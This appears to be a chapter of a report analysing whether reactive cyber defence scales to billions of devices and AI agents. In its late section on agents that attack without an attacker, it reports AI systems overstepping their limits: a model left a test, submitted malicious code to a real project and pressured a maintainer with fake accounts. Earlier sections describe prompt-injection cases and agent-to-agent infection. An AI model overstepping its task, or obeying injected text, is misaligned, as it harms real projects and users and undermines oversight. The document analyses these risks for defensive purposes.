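Defenders must also act on an alert before the intruder finishes. Capita's software raised an alert eight minutes after the break-in and detected password theft the next day, and staff noticed suspicious activity on three more machines before the intruder copied any data. Suppose the 20 steps take five minutes each and containment takes 30 minutes from the alert. An alert in the last six steps then comes too late, and the chance of stopping the intruder falls from 88% to 77%. If AI cuts each step to one minute, the intruder finishes in 20 minutes, and even an alert at the first step comes too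 late.

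## When reacting can match preventing

Defenders who contain some intruders too late can still do well over many attacks if they use each attack to decide what to protect next. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that such a defender can do almost as well as one who plans the best possible fixed defence in advance. The proof needs conditions that many networks don't meet, but it shows that reactive defenders don't always have to lose.

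### Moving the budget towards the attacks

Barth and colleagues model a system as an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker can take. At the dental practice, one step might lead from the internet to the booking server and the next from there to the patient database. The attacker collects a reward at each stop. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and an attacker who takes a step pays

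cost of the step = money spent defending it / its attack surface.

The attack surface measures how hard the step is to defend. It is like the width of a hallway that the defender blocks with a brick wall, because a wider hallway needs more bricks to reach the same height.

Suppose the server is worth $1,000 to an attacker and the database $9,000. The step to the server has an attack surface of 9, the step to the database has a surface of 1, and the defender has $18,000 to spend. If the defender splits the budget equally, the attacker pays $1,000 for the server and $9,000 for the database, which is what they are worth. If the defender spends everything on the server, the attacker pays $2,000 for both and gains $10,000. If the defender spends everything on the database, the attacker gets the server for free.

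A proactive defender in this model knows every step and every reward, chooses the best division of the budget and keeps it. A reactive defender knows only the steps that attackers have already used. After each attack, the reactive defender gives every known step a weight of

(1/*β*)^(number of attacks that used it / attack surface)

and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. The number *β*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the defender reacts. Suppose *β* is one half and all attack surfaces are 1. After three attacks by email and one through the website, the weights are 8 and 2, so email gets 80% of the budget. If the next attack comes through the website, the weights are 8 and 4, and email's share falls to 67%. The rule moves *β* closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so that the defender doesn't overreact to the latest one.

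The theorem concerns the attacker's average profit per attack, meaning rewards minus costs. After *T* attacks on a system with *E* steps, this profit exceeds what the best fixed defence would have allowed by at most

*B*√(ln *E* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *E* + *m*)/*T*,

where *B* is the budget and *m* is the average of 1 divided by the attack surface. With 1,000 steps, each with an attack surface of 1, the excess is at most 26% of the budget after 100 attacks, 6.7% after 1,000 and 1.9% after 10,000. With a trillion steps, the defender needs about 4,000 attacks to get down to 6.7%. Making the system a billion times larger therefore only quadruples the number of attacks the defender has to learn from.

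The result is less favourable if attackers care about their return, meaning rewards divided by costs. Their return under the reactive rule still approaches their return under the best fixed defence, but the number of attacks needed to guarantee this grows with the square of the total attack surface of the entry steps. If a system has fifty times as many equally exposed entrances, the guarantee requires at least 2,500 times as many attacks. Defenders may learn faster in practice, because the theorem covers the worst case.

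Reacting can even beat planning when the defender doesn't know what attackers want. Suppose 1,000 machines look alike and only one holds anything valuable. A planner who can't tell which one has to protect them all equally, so the attacker gets 1,000 times the return that a fully informed planner would allow. A reactive defender learns which machine matters by seeing which one attackers choose.

### The conditions at the scale of billions

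The theorem requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget freely and that the defender sees how each attack happened.

A dental practice may not survive even one ransomware attack. If it survives and suffers one serious attack a year, it will need a thousand years to learn from 1,000 attacks. A monitoring company with 10,000 similar customers sees that many in about five weeks, and it can survive an attack that ruins one of them. Scale therefore helps to meet this condition when many customers share a defender and use similar systems, but not when an attack reaches everyone at once. The Slammer worm spread so fast that what defenders learned came too late for nearly every vulnerable machine. Barth and colleagues themselves call reactive defence ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later round in which to use what it learned.

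A company can move budget by reassigning staff from firewalls to databases, but nobody can do this for the internet as a whole. A bank that saves money on one defence doesn't spend it on repairing a stranger's TV box, and most owners of such boxes have no security budget.

In the model, the defender also sees the attacker's whole path after each attack and can respond before the next one. BRICKSTORM's operators stayed hidden, on average, for longer than many organisations keep the logs that would show their path. Attacks can also come too fast for the defender to respond between them. The AI agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. A defender who adjusts the budget once an hour would have met all 11 attacks with the same defences, so they count as roughly one round of learning.

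Even where all three conditions hold, a defender who matches the best fixed defence isn't necessarily safe. If a network grows fiftyfold and the budget stays the same, the best fixed defence gets much weaker, and a reactive defender who matches it loses just as badly. The model also assumes that spending can make a step more expensive for the attacker but can never block it. Barth and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing Rescorla's work on the rate at which people find flaws. The theorem therefore compares only two ways of dividing a budget, and doesn't compare reacting with designing systems to remove a whole class of attack.

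### Waiting to see which attack works

A defender may also have good reason to leave some known weaknesses open at first. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled an "iterated weakest link" contest. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that the defender hasn't blocked, if that attack is profitable, and the defender may then block it. The defender knows what each defence costs but is unsure which attack is cheapest.

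When British shops began to require a PIN instead of a signature for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the physical card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then introduced card readers that check the PIN for online payments too.

In one version of the model, the defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further one $1,000 more. A defender who knows these costs exactly blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, because a twelfth would cost $26,000, more than the loss it causes. The table compares a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add more later:

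| Uncertainty about attack costs | All defences bought at the start | More defences added after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 defences, no attacks | 11 initial defences, no attacks |
| 1 (moderate) | 12 defences, attacks in 2.4% of rounds | 9 initial defences, attacks in 6.1% of rounds |
| 4 (high) | No defences, attacks in every round | 7 initial defences, attacks in 15.7% of rounds |
| 8 (very high) | No defences, attacks in every round | 3 initial defences, attacks in 32.7% of rounds |

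At moderate uncertainty, the defender who waits suffers more attacks but wastes less money on defences against attacks that never come. This defender's net return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for one who buys everything at the start, so a breach doesn't prove that the victim spent too little. At high uncertainty, a defender who can't add defences later gives up on defence, because they can't tell which ones will matter.

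Waiting is less attractive if defences require large investments that the defender can't recover. Böhme and Moore found that such costs make it worthwhile to buy more protection at the start when uncertainty is moderate. Their analysis counts only the defender's own losses, but the owner of an infected camera may save money by waiting while the camera's traffic takes a hospital offline.

Cheaper attacks would change the result too. If AI halved the cost of every attack in this example, the most expensive of the 25 would cost $19,500, so all 25 would be profitable. The attacker in the model uses only one weakness per round, but a team of AI agents could try all of them in the same afternoon.

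### One repair for a billion machines

These models leave out the defender's economies of scale. Suppose a software maker spends $1 million finding a flaw and writing and testing the patch, plus a tenth of a cent to send the patch to each machine. The repair costs about $1 per machine if there are a million machines, but only a fifth of a cent per machine if there are a billion.

Automatic updates make such savings possible because nobody has to visit the machine and the owner doesn't have to decide anything. Microsoft can send one Windows update to more than a billion machines. In the earlier example, defenders who could repair only 25 million endpoints a year fell further behind as the network grew. With automatic updates, repairs are limited by how many different patches software makers can write and test. A trillion endpoints that run the same thousand programs need no more patches than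 20 billion endpoints running those programs. This is the strongest objection to the premise that repair capacity must grow more slowly than the number of endpoints. It doesn't apply to the many TV boxes and routers that no longer get updates.

Detection can also scale, so that the share of customers compromised falls as their number grows. Suppose an attacker uses the same technique on a monitoring company's customers, one after another, and the company has a 10% chance of noticing each break-in. On average, the first break-in it notices is the tenth, and it can then block the technique for everyone else. Ten victims are 1% of a thousand customers, but only 0.001% of a million.

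Response time adds to the number of victims but doesn't by itself remove the advantage. The PaperCut agents made 78 break-ins in the first hour of their mass attack. If an attacker broke into customers at that rate and the block took an hour, the total would rise from 10 victims to about 88, which is still less than 0.01% of a million customers. The advantage disappears if the attacker can strike all customers before the block arrives, or if AI varies the technique so much that blocking one attempt doesn't stop the next.

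### When both sides invest more

Growth may also bring more spending on attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders independently find and fix *D*. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

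*A*(1 − *D*/*N*),

as long as neither side has found them all. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, attackers end up with 90 usable flaws if each side finds 100, and with 250 if each finds 500. But they have only 90 again if each side finds 900, and none if each finds all 1,000. More investment therefore favours attackers at first and defenders later.

The same pattern appears when an army defends a border. When both sides have few troops, the attacker can concentrate its forces where the line is thin, but this stops working once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line in strength.

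Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for this pattern:

- Fully defending any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, attackers can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at one point, and almost nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about defending every point. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of the interceptors hit, 1 missile gets through when 10 are fired at the ship, and 100 get through when 1,000 are fired. Enough interceptors might in theory form a wall around the ship, but they would get in each other's way. Adding missiles on both sides therefore keeps favouring the attacker.

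Software can fail the conditions too. In the model, defenders fix every flaw they find, but in practice many stay unfixed. If each side finds *x* of the *N* flaws and defenders fix only a fraction *f* of theirs, attackers are left with *x*(1 − *fx*/*N*) usable flaws. When *f* is one half or less, this number never falls as *x* rises towards *N*, so more effort on both sides never helps the defender. Anthropic had confirmed patches for 12% of the flaws it reported. If defenders fixed only that share and both sides found all 1,000 flaws, attackers could still use 880.

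New flaws can also keep defenders from ever catching up. The model assumes that programmers add none during the period it covers. Suppose instead that they add 1,000 a year and that attackers and defenders are equally fast at finding them. Attackers then find about 500 a year first, however fast both sides become. Speed still helps defenders, because they find those 500 sooner. If it takes them a year on average to find a flaw and another 43 days to patch every machine, attackers have about 560 usable flaws at any moment. If both sides search ten times as fast, the number falls to about 110. Without faster patching, though, it can't fall below about 59. (This counts only flaws that attackers find first.)

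Adding endpoints matters here mainly if it brings new software. More copies of one program don't add flaws for defenders to find, but fifty times as much code probably does. If the number of flaws and the effort on both sides all grow fiftyfold, attackers end up with fifty times as many usable flaws, and defenders never reach the point where further investment helps them.

Defenders might benefit sooner if both sides use similar AI tools. The two sides will then probably find many of the same flaws, and an attacker can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this overlap helps the defence and could offset the attackers' early gains.

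### Patches written by AI

If AI could write reliable patches, defenders might fix most of the flaws they find. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI patching in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven finalist teams built AI systems to find and patch them. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the teams could not intervene once they had deployed their systems.

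DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. That time doesn't include installing the patches on users' machines.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the contest, counted 25 flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. That is just under the half that defenders would need to fix in the calculation above.

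It is hard to say how difficult the planted flaws were. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) used a subset found in newly changed Java code, and describes those flaws as deliberately non-trivial and often spread over several files. But Zhang and colleagues found that a simple AI agent could correctly patch about half of the full set of 63 flaws.

They also found that passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct. For each of the 63 flaws, they gave two simpler agents an input that triggered it and asked for a patch. Claude Code, a general programming agent, wrote patches that passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and experts judged 26 of them wrong. The model fees were $120 and $222 respectively, while expert review took a working week for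 each agent. Human review could therefore remain the bottleneck even when writing patches costs almost nothing.

Some wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an infinite loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the mistake that caused the loop. Other patches blocked one route to a flaw but left another open. Some changed what the program did, such as one that gave images the wrong colours at the edges, and at least one created a memory leak.

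The two highest-scoring systems in the contest did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Systems with more accurate patches tended to test them against several inputs that triggered the bug, feed random data to the repaired program or have an AI model review the result. Two other finalists got most of their patches wrong, largely because they submitted many bad patches for a few tasks.

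These error rates come from models released in 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. People also write incomplete patches. Mayoral-Vilches cites a test in which AI agents found 18 older patches that had not fully fixed the flaws they targeted.

The winner of the contest scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept working throughout. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space to build, which probably crashed two of the other systems. All seven teams later published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable elsewhere because they depended on the contest's cloud servers. After these researchers adapted the winning system to run on ordinary machines, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

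### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Unlike in a patching contest, the defenders faced attackers trying to get in first. In each match, two AI teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

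Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one flaw on their own machine and 13 (28.3%) broke into the opponent's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But only 11 teams (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and 7 (15.2%) did both and also kept the attacker out. Neither figure differs significantly from the 28.3% that broke in.

A sample of 46 teams is too small to rule out a large gap in difficulty between attack and defence, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that they are equally hard. When break-ins are compared with patching that preserved full availability, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers.

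The tasks were also unequal. Defenders had administrator access to their machines and needed to patch only one flaw to count as successful, while attackers started with only an address. The strictest criterion, however, is biased against defenders. Attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, but most of the defenders of those 33 still failed by this criterion because they patched nothing or interrupted a service. Mayoral-Vilches later wrote that AI defenders "out-patch attackers" in such tests, which is true only by the most lenient measure.

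Alias Robotics, which employs two of the researchers, makes the tool that ran the agents. The company's AI model later played similar matches against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that 40–50% of these matches ended in ties.

More than half of the teams that patched a flaw lost some availability. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings, and people sometimes had to redirect them. A mistake like this loses the team points on a practice machine, but an automatic update can repeat the same kind of mistake on millions of machines.

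### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a new file that its monitoring software used to recognise certain attacks. The file made the software look for 21 pieces of information, but the software had only 20. When it tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines kept crashing on restart before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to delete the faulty one by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 2 million hours. The central distribution that gives defenders economies of scale had turned one mistake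 into millions of separate repairs.

An attacker who takes over an update channel can do worse. In 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, following security advice to keep their software up to date.

Releasing updates in stages reduces the damage from mistakes. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent files like the one that failed to everyone at once. It has since begun releasing those files in stages too.

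Staging also delays protection, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast attackers are moving. Suppose a company protects 10 million machines, one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that receives it, and each crash costs $500. Sending an update to everyone at once then causes an average of $500,000 in damage. If the company first sends it to 1% of machines and waits an hour for problems to appear, the average falls to $5,000. If each intrusion costs $50,000, the $495,000 saved would cover about ten, so the company should wait unless it expects attackers to break into more than ten extra machines during that hour. Against a campaign as fast as the PaperCut one, it would do better to send the update to everyone immediately.

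## What a trillion AI agents would change

The remaining premise is that AI agents increase both the number of endpoints and the speed of attack. The PaperCut campaign leaves little doubt that they speed up attacks, but the increase in endpoints is much less certain, partly because people count different things as agents.

### Counting agents

*Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) says that the internet, built for about five billion people with browsers, may soon have to serve "trillions of always-on software actors". It gives no date or calculation. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar has also used the figure of a trillion, and one vendor has forecast five trillion agents by 2030. The market research firm IDC expects far fewer, 1.3 billion by 2028. A trillion would be about 770 times IDC's forecast, or roughly 120 agents for every person alive.

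These figures may count different things. Suppose the dental practice has one account for an agent that answers email. The software starts a new copy for each of 60 emails a day, and each copy runs for 30 seconds. Counting identities gives one agent, and counting tasks gives 60 a day. Counting the copies running at a given moment usually gives zero, because they run for only half an hour a day in total.

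A trillion AI agents is plausible if each task counts as an agent. Raskar and colleagues note that cloud companies already run trillions of small programs a month that start on request and stop when they finish, though few of these are AI agents. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 60 billion agent runs in total, a figure from CrewAI, a platform for building agents. It also cites over 100,000 groups of agents a day. If CrewAI had run that many groups every day for two years, each group would have needed about 800 runs to reach 60 billion, so the two figures probably count different things.

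It is hard to imagine a trillion agents working at once, because they would need so much electricity. If each drew three watts (a figure chosen for illustration), together they would use 3 terawatts, close to the roughly 3.5 terawatts that the world's power stations generate on average. But if a trillion tasks started every day and each took 30 seconds, only about 350 million would be running at any moment.

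Agent identities take almost no effort to create. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had about 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 agents each, and that a simple script could register millions more. The number of registered agents, even a trillion, might therefore be a poor guide to how many accounts are worth stealing. The argument about reactive security depends most on how many agents have permission to do something an attacker wants.

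### How an agent differs from a camera

Prompt injection can work on the agent that answers the practice's email even if its code has no errors, so programmers have no faulty line to correct. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable for this reason.

An AI agent also acts with its user's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks an office agent can do more than send junk traffic, as they could from a hijacked camera. They can read patients' messages, move appointments and perhaps pay invoices. Because these actions come from a valid account, defenders are less likely to notice each one than if the intruder used their own tools.

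An agent's short life helps defenders because a hijacking ends when the hijacked copy stops. A neglected TV box can stay infected for five years, but a copy that runs for 30 seconds can't stay hijacked for longer than that, and nobody has to repair it. But an analyst who opens the alert ten minutes later finds nothing to disconnect, and by then the agent may have forwarded a patient list or given away a password. It may also have saved the attacker's instructions in a memory that later copies read. Each new copy then starts out compromised, and the repair time is however long somebody takes to clean the memory.

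Many agents also share one model, so a single weakness or a single fix can affect all of them. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. One email could make Copilot leak internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it knew of no customers harmed by attackers. Fixes are harder to distribute when companies run downloaded copies of a model, because each company has to replace its own copy.

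### How often prompt injection works

In August 2025 Anthropic tested an agent that controls the Chrome browser on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent followed the malicious instructions in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In one case without the safeguards, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. By November Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an automated attacker that tried many techniques. The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% only roughly measures progress.

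In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, ran a public contest to attack AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported it. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about one in 30. Although most attempts failed, 10 to 100 attempts were enough to make most agents break most of the rules.

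A second contest, with results published in March 2026, had stricter rules. Contestants had to put the malicious text in something the agent read, such as a web page, and an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. The 464 contestants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 8,600 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies now have much newer models.

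A defense that lets 0.5% of attacks succeed protects well against a single malicious message. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once 39% of the time. At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, the attacker would almost always succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that has failed will often fail again, but a skilled attacker learns from the failure.

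Low attack success rates can also reflect weak attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

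Suppose every agent reads 100 outside documents a day, one document in a million carries an attack, and 1% of attacks work. Only the 1% figure resembles a measurement. Attackers would then hijack any given agent about once in 2,700 years. They would hijack 1,300 agents a day if there were 1.3 billion, and a million a day if there were a trillion. As with devices, the share of agents hijacked stays the same as the total grows.

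Because agents share models, however, the average success rate can hide rare, very large failures, as it can for software with a common flaw. A 1% success rate may mean that 99 attacks fool no agents and one fools nearly every agent that reads it. If an attacker puts that one on a page that ten million agents visit, it may fool nearly all of them within hours, before defenders have any earlier victims to learn from.

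### Infection between agents

A hijacked agent can pass the attack on if other agents read what it writes. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Agent Smith* with agents running LLaVA-1.5, a model for text and images. Each agent had a memory of recent conversations and an album of images. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept the image. The researchers then gave one agent an altered image. Any agent holding it tended to produce harmful text and to choose that image repeatedly, so the image spread from album to album without further intervention by the researchers.

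Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. A carrier that asks a question infects a healthy partner with probability *β*. In each round a carrier recovers with probability *γ*, for example because newer images have pushed the old one out of its album. On average,

change in *c* per round = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*.

The first term is halved because only one agent in each pair asks the question. If *β* is no more than 2*γ*, the infection dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. This is the epidemic threshold again, with half a contact per round and an average repair time of 1/*γ* rounds. For the infection to die out, at least half of all carriers have to recover in each round if every question infects the partner, or at least 5% if only one question in ten does.

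The condition does not depend on the number of agents, and that number barely affects how long an outbreak takes. With *β* at 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, and infecting a trillion takes about 14 more than that.

Most of the experiments used 256 agents and started with one carrier. By the 16th round, between 81% and 91% of the agents were producing the harmful text, and by the 24th about 98% or more. An attacker who could hijack only one agent per round would have reached an eighth of them in 32 rounds.

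The million-agent simulation is less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. To save computing, Gu and colleagues started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. Nearly all the agents were producing the harmful text before the 32nd round. According to the formula, starting from a single carrier would have added at least 14 rounds, which changes the result very little.

Cutting the albums from ten images to two slowed the spread. The share of agents producing harmful text in the 16th round was 44% to 56% with the smaller albums, compared with 78% to 90% with the larger ones, but it still passed 90% by about the 24th round. Using different models didn't stop the infection either. When half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on another model, an image prepared for both models infected almost all of them.

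When the researchers altered the image less, it sometimes kept spreading even though its carriers no longer produced the exact harmful text. Defenders who watched only for bad behaviour would have missed these carriers.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and the researchers could study its inner workings while preparing the image. The agents also accepted every image and interacted with unfamiliar agents in every round, which few office agents do. Written instructions, the usual form of prompt injection, infected no agents in these experiments. But later in 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that written instructions could copy themselves between agents running stronger models such as GPT-4o. Once a more capable model has accepted an attacker's instructions, it can also follow them more reliably.

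Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets their condition. A 2025 proposal called Cowpox applies the idea of the good worm to agents. Some agents create and pass on a "cure", a harmless sample that agents choose over the infectious one.

Even a low success rate per message can sustain an epidemic if agents exchange many messages. Suppose a hijacked agent messages 200 other agents a day and hijacks 1% of them. It infects two a day, so defenders have to clean each agent within 12 hours on average to stop the spread. If better models cut the rate to 0.1%, defenders have five days. If agents then start messaging 2,000 others a day, the limit returns to 12 hours. The danger from a trillion agents therefore depends mostly on how many others each one exchanges messages with.

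### Incidents on agent platforms

So far, attackers have mostly reached agents through the platforms that serve them. Wiz found that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's database. An attacker could have taken the access keys of all 1.5 million agents, or edited a popular post to send instructions to every agent that read it. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's warning.

OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, lets users install "skills" that other people publish. In February 2026 the security firm Koi checked 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's main directory and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Most tried to get users to install malware that steals passwords. An owner who installs a malicious skill gives the agent the attacker's instructions directly, so the attacker doesn't need to mislead the agent with a hidden message.

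The same month, an attacker published a tampered version of Cline, an AI agent for programmers. The attacker had apparently obtained the publishing key through another agent, which sorted Cline's bug reports and which instructions in a report's title could mislead. Users downloaded the tampered version some 4,000 times in about eight hours, and each download could install OpenClaw on their machines without their permission.

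These attacks went through hubs, such as a directory of skills or the npm registry, so none was an epidemic of the kind Gu and colleagues simulated. The Cline case still shows how an agent's permissions can let a line of text compromise a software release.

### Identity and revocation

To stop a hijacked agent, defenders have to make other systems refuse its credentials. On the web, a certificate authority issues a certificate to show that a key belongs to a particular site. Automated issuers can issue one in under a minute, but Raskar and colleagues point out that revoking one takes longer. Other computers may store a certificate's status for hours, and an access token may keep working for minutes after its owner cancels it. If an agent moves to a new address, some internet providers may keep sending visitors to the old one for a day or two.

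Slow revocation matters more for an agent that runs for 30 seconds and starts helpers of its own than for a website that stays in one place for years. Suppose the practice's agent starts a helper to fill in insurance forms and lets it read patient files. If revoking that access takes ten minutes, the helper will have finished before the access is cut off. Raskar and colleagues argue that agents need revocation within milliseconds.

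Lists of revoked certificates would also become very large. If each of a trillion agents had a certificate and 1% of those certificates were revoked, a list with 20 bytes per entry would take up 200 gigabytes.

Credentials that expire quickly make such a list less necessary, but somebody has to keep issuing new ones. A trillion agents that renewed once an hour would need 278 million credentials a second. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, produces around ten million a day, or about 116 a second. But agents wouldn't all have to depend on public issuers, because most could get credentials from their own company. A firm with 10,000 agents that renewed every minute would issue 167 a second, which ordinary servers can handle. As with false alerts, the volume is much easier to manage when thousands of firms each handle their own agents.

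Raskar and colleagues compare three options. An upgrade would keep the web's existing directories and certificates and make them faster. A switch would give agents new kinds of identifiers that they could keep when moving between hosts, and a new directory for looking up those identifiers. A hybrid would combine the two. They estimate that the upgrade would take 12 to 18 months and the switch three to five years. They belong to NANDA, a project that develops such a directory, so they have an interest in the outcome.

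Some of their arguments against the existing web are weak. They calculate that renting an older IPv4 address for each of a trillion agents would cost $400 billion a month, but there are only 4.3 billion such addresses, and many agents can share one, as websites do. They also warn that the internet's routers could not store a separate route for every agent. Routers don't need to, because one route can cover a whole network, and a single standard IPv6 network has room for 18 billion billion addresses.

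Raskar and colleagues' point about revocation is stronger, but the existing system is already changing. In April 2025 certificate issuers and browser makers agreed to reduce the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, and Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last six days. Six days is still far from milliseconds, but a switch might also take much longer than planned. IPv6 dates from the 1990s, and by Raskar and colleagues' own figures it carried only about 44% of internet traffic in 2025.

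*AgentDID* is a working example of a switch. It gives each agent an identifier, which its controller registers on a blockchain, so that agents from different companies can check each other without a central service. In tests on a trial network, operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. That is reasonable for an agent that runs for a year, but not for one that runs for 30 seconds. Even at one cent each, registering a trillion agents would cost $10 billion.

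The system also addresses a problem that faster revocation doesn't solve, which is that an agent can prove who it is and still mislead others about what it can do. Xu, Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, in which a malicious agent advertised its abilities so well that other agents kept giving it their tasks, without breaking any identity check. *AgentDID* also requires agents to prove facts about their current state, such as their workload. But knowing that an agent is genuine and has spare capacity doesn't reveal whether an email misled it a minute ago. ChainDrop's valid certificates had the same limitation. Even fast revocation is reactive because it begins only after somebody notices a problem, whereas limits on what agents may do don't depend on anyone noticing.

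### Agents that attack without an attacker

An agent can also do damage without being hijacked. AISI runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to complete an attack. In July 2026, during a comparison of two ranges across seven models and 122 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

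This was one of several such cases. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a follow-up in which another AI system simulated every target, so no action could reach the real world. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, and all the agents were taking a hacking test, so the results don't measure how often agents would do this in everyday tasks such as booking appointments.

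These cases add a source of attacks that the argument from scale usually leaves out. The shortage of attackers that Herley describes limits attacks by people, but an agent that oversteps its task can attack without a criminal choosing the target. If one task in a billion led to such an attack, a trillion tasks a day would produce 1,000 attacks. Nobody has measured the true rate in ordinary use.

### AI attacks on simulated company networks

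Results from AISI's ranges show how quickly the attacking side has improved. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network without active defenders, and AISI says a full attack on it takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI then built Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and the designers didn't plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

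AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The table also includes earlier results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* on The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower:

| Model | Range | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
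| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

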